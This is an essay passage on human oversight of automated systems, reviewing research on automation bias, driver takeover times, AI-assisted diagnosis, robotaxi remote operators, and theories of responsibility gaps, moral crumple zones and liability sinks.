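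The volunteers were therefore able to spot the faults, but they gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. That is sensible until the machine fails. This is also why it was risky for Uber to give its lone supervisors a second task.

Experience offers limited protection against complacency and bias. In a review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented bias.

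### Taking back control of a car

Drivers of Level 3 cars may stop watching the road, so researchers have measured how long they need to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 people in a simulated car on a motorway at 70 mph and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), they reported a median of about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and about 800 metres in 26. A designer who plans for the median driver therefore leaves many others without enough time.

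In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave distracted drivers either five or seven seconds to take over from an automated car before it would reach an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner, but their decisions were generally poorer.

In *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking back control. A company that measures only how long drivers take to put their hands on the wheel will therefore underestimate how long their driving remains impaired.

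Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took longer to take back control when they were holding a device or looking at another task. They were faster when the car's request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The laboratory figures may therefore be optimistic, because a volunteer expects something to happen within the hour, while a car's owner may have gone months without a request.

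A car could also adjust to its driver. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) describes SafeSCAD, a project that trained a neural network to predict how a distracted driver would respond to a takeover request. A car with such a predictor might request a takeover earlier, or not hand over at all. However, it could only give the driver extra time if it detected the approaching problem early enough.

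### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A doctor has more time than a driver, but bad advice from a machine can still mislead them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases.

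Doctors who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be due to the loss of good advice in three cases. The trial shows that the doctors did not fully correct the errors, but not whether they would have done better without AI.

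In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still cut the most experienced group's accuracy by nearly half. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a working product's would be, and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their ratings.

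### What happens to skill

Bainbridge's prediction about fading skill is harder to test, because researchers have to observe people over months of ordinary work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

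The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn.

The study was observational, and something other than skill, such as the mix of patients or the workload, may have changed. In the later period, examinations *with* the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. If the software helps at all, lost skill alone does not easily explain this, unless the doctors also searched less carefully when they had it. The result gives hospitals good reason to track unaided performance, but it does not establish how much skill the doctors lost.

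### A trial in which sharing the work succeeded

The strongest evidence that AI advice can improve people's decisions comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In earlier interim results, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

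Radiologists and software divided the work differently here than in the experiments with faulty advice. In standard screening, two radiologists read every woman's images. In the AI group, the software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the images with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas.

The radiologists therefore kept their usual job of looking for cancer and did not have to watch for the machine to fail. One person still read every examination, including those the software rated low-risk, and a second person read those it rated most likely to contain a cancer. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, the machine supplied a ready-made answer and was not used to decide how much human attention a case would get.

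The trial measured the arrangement as a whole, so its results don't show how often radiologists corrected the software, or how well they would read without it after several years of using it. Finding more cancers at screening can also mean finding some that would never have caused harm, so cancers that appeared between screenings are a better sign of what the readers missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

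### How much a reviewer adds

The reviewer's catch rate strongly affects how much harm remains. As an invented example, suppose a machine makes a harmful error once in 1,000 cases. If the reviewer catches 90% of these errors, one harm in 10,000 cases remains. If the catch rate falls to 40%, six harms in 10,000 cases remain.

At 50 cases a day, the reviewer would see an error about once every 20 working days, and so would get little practice at catching errors and have little reason to stay suspicious. Suppose the manufacturer improves the machine so that it errs once in 2,000 cases, and the reviewer relaxes as a result, catching 40% of errors instead of 90%. Three cases in 10,000 would then end in harm, up from one. With this less attentive reviewer, the machine would have to err only once in 6,000 cases to bring harm back to its earlier rate.

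Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. If this reviewer wrongly overrides the machine once in 1,000 cases, and each mistake does harm, the overrides add about ten harms per 10,000 cases, while even the attentive reviewer prevents only nine. A manufacturer that multiplies the machine's error rate by an assumed human error rate can therefore get the combined error rate badly wrong, because the two rates affect each other and the reviewer makes errors of a different kind.

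### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies took the supervisor out of the car but kept workers available remotely. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about these workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, compares their answers. The table draws on that comparison and the companies' letters. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and worker, in milliseconds (ms).

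| Company | Where the staff work | The most they can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Suggest or approve a path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
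| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo, the largest operator, gave the most detail about staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of its agents are in the Philippines. The agents do not monitor the cars. When the driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a qualified agent who is free, and the exchange usually lasts seconds. Waymo's letter to Markey adds that the software resolves most of its requests itself before the agent replies, and that nobody had used the 2 mph function outside training.

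Working conditions vary by company. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day and night shifts at Aurora, with breaks and training in managing fatigue.

All seven companies declined to disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software. Waymo may be right about that, but outsiders cannot judge how far a fleet depends on its staff without the number. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These percentages show the mix of interactions but not how many there were.

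Markey's office worried most about delay and about staff abroad without US driving licences. Delay matters greatly when someone is driving remotely, because a car at 10 mph moves about 1.3 metres in 300 ms. Tesla therefore left out important information by not disclosing its delays. Delay matters less when the person only gives advice, since they need seconds to look at the scene and respond. Two incidents point to different weaknesses.

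In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

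The agent was in Michigan, so distance and a foreign workforce do not explain the error. The companies had all assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. Such a check can work when an agent suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it. It is much weaker when the software relies on the agent for a fact it cannot establish itself.

The problem in Austin also went beyond one agent. Waymo said it had completed a software fix for school buses by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents reported to federal regulators came later. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles.

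The other incident was a power cut that blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

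A small staff can serve a large fleet as long as cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many need it at once. If 300 cars sent requests together, all 70 agents were free and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about two minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction, and might need help again at the next one. Stopped cars can also trap each other, and Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, observed that staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they make fewer requests.

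These failures have to be weighed against Waymo's overall record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, according to company figures reported in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). The cars and their remote staff both contributed to that record, and nobody can separate their contributions without knowing how often the staff help.

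Regulators have begun to act. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill. California adopted new rules in April 2026 that include training and licensing standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also report when a car is stuck in a traffic lane, and for how long. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes this reporting rule as covering cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. The rule would apparently not cover a car that blocks a junction until an agent sends advice and then moves off by itself.

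### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, says that to oversee a machine well, a person needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The experiments on drivers and doctors suggest listing time and competence separately, which gives five practical conditions.

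The first is the power to intervene. A doctor can reject a rating, but a remote agent who sees a car heading into danger may only be able to send a suggestion.

The kind of information people get matters, and more is not always better. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how detailed explanations can tire busy clinicians and push them towards simply accepting the machine's advice. A short warning that half of a patient's test results are missing would probably help more than a long account of how the model works.

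People need enough time to understand the situation as well as to act, as the driving experiments show. To remain competent, they also need to stay in practice, so a hospital might schedule some colonoscopies without the software.

Motive is the easiest condition to neglect. Waymo measures its human agents on correctness and handling time, and suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake until the agent retrains. Each policy is reasonable alone, but together they could encourage agents to answer quickly and discourage them from admitting mistakes.

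Developers seldom study these conditions. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 British-funded projects, and only one, on AI for ambulance calls, used a method for understanding the wider workplace. They warn that when nobody is clearly responsible for a system, poor oversight can let hazards go unnoticed.

### The objection that oversight rules give false comfort

Ben Green thinks many policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He cites evidence that people are generally poor at overseeing algorithms, and argues that the policies therefore offer little protection while making an agency's use of a flawed algorithm look acceptable. In his view, they also let the agency and the vendor blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

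Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviewed and approved the plan.

The Swedish trial is a partial answer, since it shows that people and software can do better together than people alone. But it also supports Green's remedy, because the researchers tested a specific division of work on a large number of women before anyone had to rely on it, whereas most oversight rules assume without testing that the person will cope.

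Another reply is that overseers also need oversight. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes that institutions distrust overseers by default and adopt measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and outside review. These measures could work for a benefits office, but they would not help a driver who has six seconds to respond.

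People may also be worth keeping in the decision for reasons other than catching errors. A patient can tell a doctor something missing from the records and ask the doctor to justify the decision. Green's objection still applies if the hospital also counts the doctor as a safeguard against wrong ratings, because catching those is a separate job that needs its own evidence.

Operators can collect some of that evidence cheaply. Airport security software sometimes inserts a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert and records how many of these images they miss. A hospital could measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by mixing in old cases with known outcomes, provided no test case could affect a real patient's care.

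## How responsibility is lost or falls on the wrong person

Even a well-tested reviewer misses some errors, and when a missed error hurts somebody, people want to know who is responsible. Part of the difficulty in deciding this begins when engineers design the machine and turn what they want it to do into a specification.

### What designers want and what they can specify

Burton and colleagues use the term semantic gap for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what is written in its specification. They say the gap arises because the setting is too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is hard to predict, and the machine takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement, which nobody had needed to write down as rules.

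One example is the AI Clinician, software that advises intensive-care staff on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About one in five of these patients dies within 90 days. Staff can raise a patient's low blood pressure with intravenous fluids or with drugs called vasopressors, and doctors disagree about the right balance. The software uses 48 variables from the electronic record to place the patient in one of 750 states. For each four-hour step, it recommends either no dose or one of four dose ranges for fluids, and does the same for vasopressors.

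The designers want the patient to recover, but they could only specify a narrower goal, which was to choose the treatment most likely to move the patient towards states with higher scores. The calculation ignores the patient's history, so two patients in the same state get the same advice, even if one has been improving all night and the other has been getting worse.

Sepsis treatment adds to the problem because it changes as new drugs and infections appear. The nurse at the bedside also controls the dose, so the patient may not receive what the software advised. The software has only the numbers that staff enter, which do not capture everything about a patient's fluids. It might therefore recommend more fluid for someone a clinician could see is already waterlogged. A busy clinician may stop questioning the advice, but one who always works out the treatment independently gains little from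 the software.

Testing does not easily reveal these mismatches. The most direct test would be to follow the software's advice and see how patients fare, but bad advice could kill them. The developers instead compared the software's recommendations with decisions clinicians had already made. This required modelling the clinicians as if they also decided only from the patient's present state, so the test left out some of the same factors as the software.

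Machine learning may not make the semantic gap in driving easier to close. Engineers can supply examples instead of writing a rule for every situation, but they then have to show that the system learned what they wanted, which may be just as hard. A semantic gap can also be quite simple, as when Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

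If designers cannot say in full what a machine should do, or predict what it will do, it may be unfair to blame them for the harm it causes. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, developed this worry into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The manufacturer of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case, because its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its code.
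3. The people using the machine cannot control it either if it has better information than they do, or works too fast for them to follow.
4. Some machines will therefore cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so it must find another way to deal with such harm.

Zoe Porter, who worked with Burton on the semantic gap, examines the conditions of control and knowledge closely in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021). In one invented case, a woman is riding in her self-driving car past a park, where sunlight through the trees casts stripes across the road. A child runs out from behind parked cars. The striped light delays detection by a few seconds, and the car issues a transition demand that leaves the woman too little time to take over. The car hits and injures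 the child.

Most philosophers accept that blame requires some control and knowledge, but they disagree about how much. The woman chose to use the car, so she had some control over whether it was on that road, but none over how its sensors dealt with striped light. A doctor using the AI Clinician has much more control, and can examine the patient and reject the advice, but may have little idea why the software gave it.

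The claim that manufacturers cannot predict how their machines will behave holds only in some cases. If the car fails under trees because its engineers forgot to test it there, they made a mistake and could have known about the problem. The claim is more convincing when harm arises from a combination of circumstances that nobody could reasonably have tested. Porter imagines a robot that helps care-home residents to stand up and adapts to their preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the robot pulls too hard and wrenches his shoulders.

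The AI Clinician is predictable by comparison. It has two treatments with five possible amounts of each, which makes 25 combinations, and it recommends one combination for each of its 750 states. After training, its developers could print all of its advice in a 750-row table and ask specialists to read it. The developers still could not be sure that each row was right for every patient in that state, but they know that the software ignores history and physical examination, and they can tell the hospital so.

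Matthias's argument is stronger for machines that keep learning while in use. He describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its manufacturer has to allow some errors for it to improve.

The claim that users lack control fits the woman in the car, who had only seconds, better than it fits the doctor. It fits the doctor too if the hospital allows so little time per patient that the doctor cannot check the advice, but then the hospital must answer for allowing so little time.

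Even where nobody could foresee a particular injury, somebody usually accepted the risk of injuries like it. Matthias sets this aside because, he says, knowing how 97% of lifts perform guarantees nothing about a single error and so does not help settle who is responsible. This is probably the weakest point in his argument. A company that expects its cars to injure one person every so many million miles has decided to expose people to that risk, and others can fairly ask it to justify the decision. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning buyers of the dangers.

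Society may be willing to give such machines up. Hospitals treated sepsis before the AI Clinician, and each can decline to use it.

### Whether the gap is real, and whether it is bad

Burton and colleagues point out that ignorance has never excused people who were negligent in not finding out. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) applies this to organisations. He argues that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they did not foresee that particular one. By this standard, Uber's managers could hardly plead ignorance when a supervisor watched her phone, since the company had already caught others breaking its phone ban.

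This reply removes much of the supposed gap, but it is strongest when a company was plainly careless, because engineers have not yet agreed on good practice for learning systems. Porter therefore focuses on harm that people failed to foresee without being negligent. She accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when harm occurs, but denies that this leaves nobody responsible.

Porter compares this to drunk driving. A drunk driver may have little control over the car when it hits a child, but is responsible for having drunk and then driven. Similarly, people who delegate a task to a machine choose to give up some control, and Porter traces the harm back to that choice. In the autonomous car case, these people include the woman who used the car and those who designed and approved it. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out when they assessed the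 risk, or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk to others.

The comparison with drunk driving supports part of Porter's conclusion better than the rest. Driving drunk is already wrong, but riding in an approved car is not, so blaming the woman requires a further reason. And if everyone took care and the purpose was good, then by Porter's own tests people must answer for the harm but nobody deserves blame for it, which Matthias would call a responsibility gap. Porter and Matthias therefore disagree less about blame than they seem to.

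Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap, because responsibility takes several forms and people can usually use another when one is unavailable. For example, they might demand an explanation when nobody could fairly be resented. Peter Königs, another sceptic, challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and explain why they would be bad. Ordinary accidents, after all, often leave nobody to blame, and societies cope with them through insurance and public funds.

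John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps could be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs or hurts someone, and the person who chooses may feel guilty for years. Delegating such a choice to a machine could spare people that burden. Lauritz Munch and colleagues also argue that gaps can have value. As Ryan and colleagues summarise the argument, gaps avoid unfair blame and relieve people of the burden of deciding. Ryan and colleagues reject it because they want to learn from accidents and to keep people out of positions where they could face unfair blame.

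Both sides have a point, since we can relieve an intensive-care doctor of guilt and still ask the developer for an explanation. But the company could use the doctor's relief from guilt as an excuse not to give one. If nobody has to explain why the AI Clinician recommended too much fluid, the system is unlikely to be corrected.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, which makes it easier to see what each remedy would fix. In the case of the AI Clinician, there would be a culpability gap if nobody deserved blame for a death. There would be a moral accountability gap if the doctor could not explain the treatment to the family because the software's reasons were obscure, and a public accountability gap if a public hospital could not account to citizens for its use of the software. There would be an active responsibility gap if the developers did not realise,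 or did not care, that preventing such deaths was part of their job. Better explanations might help the doctor and the hospital without making anyone culpable, and training developers in their duties could prevent deaths.

### Three ways that blame misses its target

Sometimes the people who deserve blame do not receive it, or someone else bears most of it. The table compares three such failures with the responsibility gap.

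| Failure | What goes wrong | Who bears the consequences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame | Nobody takes the blame | A care robot reacts to a combination of events that nobody could have tested |
| Problem of many hands | Many people contributed, and outsiders cannot tell who is responsible | Often nobody, or whoever is easiest to identify | Several departments each remove one safeguard from a test fleet |
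| Moral crumple zone | The public blames the person nearest the machine for a failure of the whole system | The supervisor | A pilot gets a few confusing minutes to rescue an aircraft |
| Liability sink | The supervisor is the easiest person to hold liable for the machine's errors | The supervisor, often a clinician | A doctor follows wrong advice from software that nobody can fully explain |

### Many hands

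Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands among government officials, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible for it. With autonomous systems, these people are suppliers, data scientists, managers and regulators. The problem differs from a responsibility gap because some of them may well have been at fault. Porter cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning against confusing obscure responsibility with absent responsibility.

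Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because this treats everyone in it alike, however much or little each person did. He prefers to pursue individuals further than investigators usually do, and to reject some familiar excuses, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse worked for one employee, it would work for each of the others, and nobody would be responsible for something that several people were willing to do.

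He also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It is hard to say who at Uber was responsible for Elaine Herzberg's death, but easier to find out who removed the second crew member, who approved that decision, and whether anyone asked what else the second person had been doing.

The harm an organisation does can be far greater than the faults of its members seem to warrant. Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design. They would watch for structural weaknesses and correct them or recommend changes, and if they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame the next time harm occurred. Diagrams that record who has which duty serve a similar purpose. Thompson admits that his remedy increases the number of people involved. These overseers also need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know most about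 an organisation tend to depend on it.

### The person nearest the machine

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology's reputation and harms them.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, which made the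 correction look like a mistake.

French investigators identified several causes, including the sensors and how the aircraft presented information. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

According to Elish, the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when the handover itself leads to an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A moral crumple zone is therefore more than a scapegoat, because the design sets the person up to take the blame before anything goes wrong.

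Human operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of telling that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had had months to find the cause. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident.

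That description fits the crash in Tempe. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the supervisor might face charges. She pleaded guilty in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Brand, 2026, *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice*). She bore some of the blame, but focusing on her made it easy to overlook the managers who had left her alone in the car.

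Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which cannot show how common the pattern is. Experiments on whom people blame can test it more directly.

### The person easiest to sue

Elish deliberately leaves legal liability aside. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) examine it in medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will take on unwanted liability, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

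In the usual arrangement, software recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or replaces it. In its guidance, NHS England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement, because they can bring a product to market faster and more cheaply by presenting it as support for a clinician rather than as a diagnostic tool.

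A harmed patient will usually find it easier to sue over the clinician's decision than over the software, because a claim against the developer requires expensive experts to prove a defect in an opaque product. The clinician's employer may pay the damages, but the patient still has to show that the clinician was at fault. Some patients may receive no compensation at all, which is a separate problem called the liability gap.

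A moral crumple zone forms after an accident, when people look for someone to blame, whereas a liability sink exists from the day the hospital installs the software. Lawton and colleagues see something similar in cars. They write that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact, yet the driver would probably be liable in a country such as Britain.

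Besides the financial risk, clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and some kill themselves. Many cope by learning from the error and helping to prevent another. That is much harder if nobody can explain why the software got it wrong, and the clinician may conclude that the only lesson is to stop using the software.

Lawton and colleagues would have the software predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending one. A diabetes program, for example, could predict a patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. The doctor would still be liable, but for a decision they understood and had really made. This seems fairer, although a doctor can trust a wrong prediction as easily as a wrong recommendation.

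The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, has asked the British government to change the law to shift more responsibility to developers, manufacturers and suppliers, according to Pulse's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors*. The society warns that doctors could face claims for rejecting AI advice that turns out to be right as well as for following advice that turns out to be wrong. It has an obvious interest in reducing doctors' liability. The liability sink is a prediction based on how negligence law works and has not yet been found as a pattern in decided cases.

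### Meaningful human control

A person can have both hands on the wheel and still have very little control over what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore define meaningful human control by two conditions, neither of which requires a person to steer.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A driverless car that slows near a school because its designers wanted to protect children meets this condition with nobody at the wheel. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

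Uber's test car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to a woman walking across the road, although everyone involved presumably wanted it to avoid pedestrians. It probably failed the tracing condition too, since Uber had no safety manager whose job was to understand the limits of both the software and the people supervising it.

The AI Clinician would fail to track a doctor's reasons if it recommended fluid for a patient who already had too much, because its data did not include that fact. It could still meet the tracing condition if the doctor had time to examine the patient and knew that the software ignored physical examinations. The hospital would therefore need to teach doctors what the software leaves out and keep enough staff for them to check it.

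The two conditions help explain what went wrong, but they are harder to use as a design standard. People have conflicting reasons, so somebody has to decide which ones the machine should track. A car that suppresses braking to give its passengers a smooth ride is responding to a human reason, but a pedestrian would want it to respond to a different one. Engineers also cannot confirm in advance that a system will track anyone's reasons in situations nobody has thought of, such as the one with the care robot and the lawnmower.

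Organisations may also satisfy the conditions only on paper. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of how emergency services might use drone swarms, describes how principles such as meaningful human control turn into audit trails, checklists and formal approvals. These may show that control exists without helping anyone to exercise it. A company could, for instance, send its supervisors on a course and record that they understand the system, which would make it easier to blame them if something went wrong.

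### Settling hard cases in advance

Burton and colleagues propose narrowing the responsibility gap during design by using reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and other beliefs, and revise any of these until they fit together reasonably well.

They have fairly ordinary cases in mind, such as a car that must cross a solid line in the middle of the road to pass an obstacle. Crossing may break a traffic law, but a car that stops when other drivers expect it to go around could be hit from behind. They think designers learn little from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and into one. It is less realistic because engineers would try to avoid such a dilemma by making the car drive cautiously.

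Suppose the obstacle is a broken-down lorry. The manufacturer brings together engineers, a lawyer and people who know city driving well, none of whom would gain personally from a particular answer. They first judge that the car should cross the line when the opposite lane is clear, as most human drivers would.

They then compare this judgement with their principles. One is that the car should obey traffic law, and the lawyer would check whether the local rules make an exception for passing a stationary vehicle. Another is that the car should not endanger people in the opposite lane for the convenience of its passengers.

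Next they consider what the car can do. Suppose it needs eight seconds and 40 metres to get past the lorry. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 107 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for about 147 metres. If the sensors can detect oncoming cars reliably at only 120 metres, the first judgement has to change. On a street where traffic moves at 20 mph, the car would need only about 112 metres of clear road, which is within the sensors' range.

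The group might therefore allow the car to cross only on 20 mph streets, and only with a clear view. Otherwise it would stop, switch on its hazard lights and request help. But drivers often exceed 20 mph, and at 25 mph the car would need about 130 metres. To allow for this, the group would have to demand better sensors, find a quicker way past the lorry, or accept some extra risk and explain why. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation with different speeds, weather and obstacles, and keep the results as reference cases for later versions of the software.

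If the car later hits someone while passing a lorry, its behaviour will reflect a decision that identifiable people made for reasons they can give. This gives the manufacturer more control and knowledge, so it is fairer to hold the manufacturer responsible.

Burton and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The method covers responsibility for the design but not for what happens afterwards, such as a hospital's decision to use software on the wrong patients. It needs firm management, or the technology could change before the discussions finish. Regulators would ideally oversee the process, which would be a significant change for most of them.

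The choice of participants also matters, because a group from one company could easily agree without hearing from cyclists or oncoming drivers, who would bear much of the risk. Burton and colleagues only sketch the method and leave its application to real projects for future work, so it is not yet clear whether it would produce better specifications than an ordinary design review.

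## The safety case for the whole system, before and after deployment

A manufacturer that has decided when its car may cross a solid line must still show that the car will follow that decision in traffic, and that the people who clean the sensors, respond to its queries and manage the fleet will do their part. It makes this argument in a safety case. At a 2024 workshop on inspection robots, six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what such a case needs. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted evidence about fallback modes as well as normal operation, guarantees that people can intervene when needed, and an explicit statement of the case's assumptions.

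### A small safety case for a driverless taxi service

A hypothetical company runs 200 driverless taxis in one American city. The top claim of its safety case is that the service is acceptably safe for passengers and everyone else on the road.

For the claim to mean much, the company has to name the software version, streets, speeds and weather it covers, and define "acceptably safe". For example, the definition might require both that the cars cause fewer serious injuries per mile than careful, sober drivers on the same streets and that the company has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. If the company later installs new software or starts using motorways, somebody has to revise the argument before it covers the service again.

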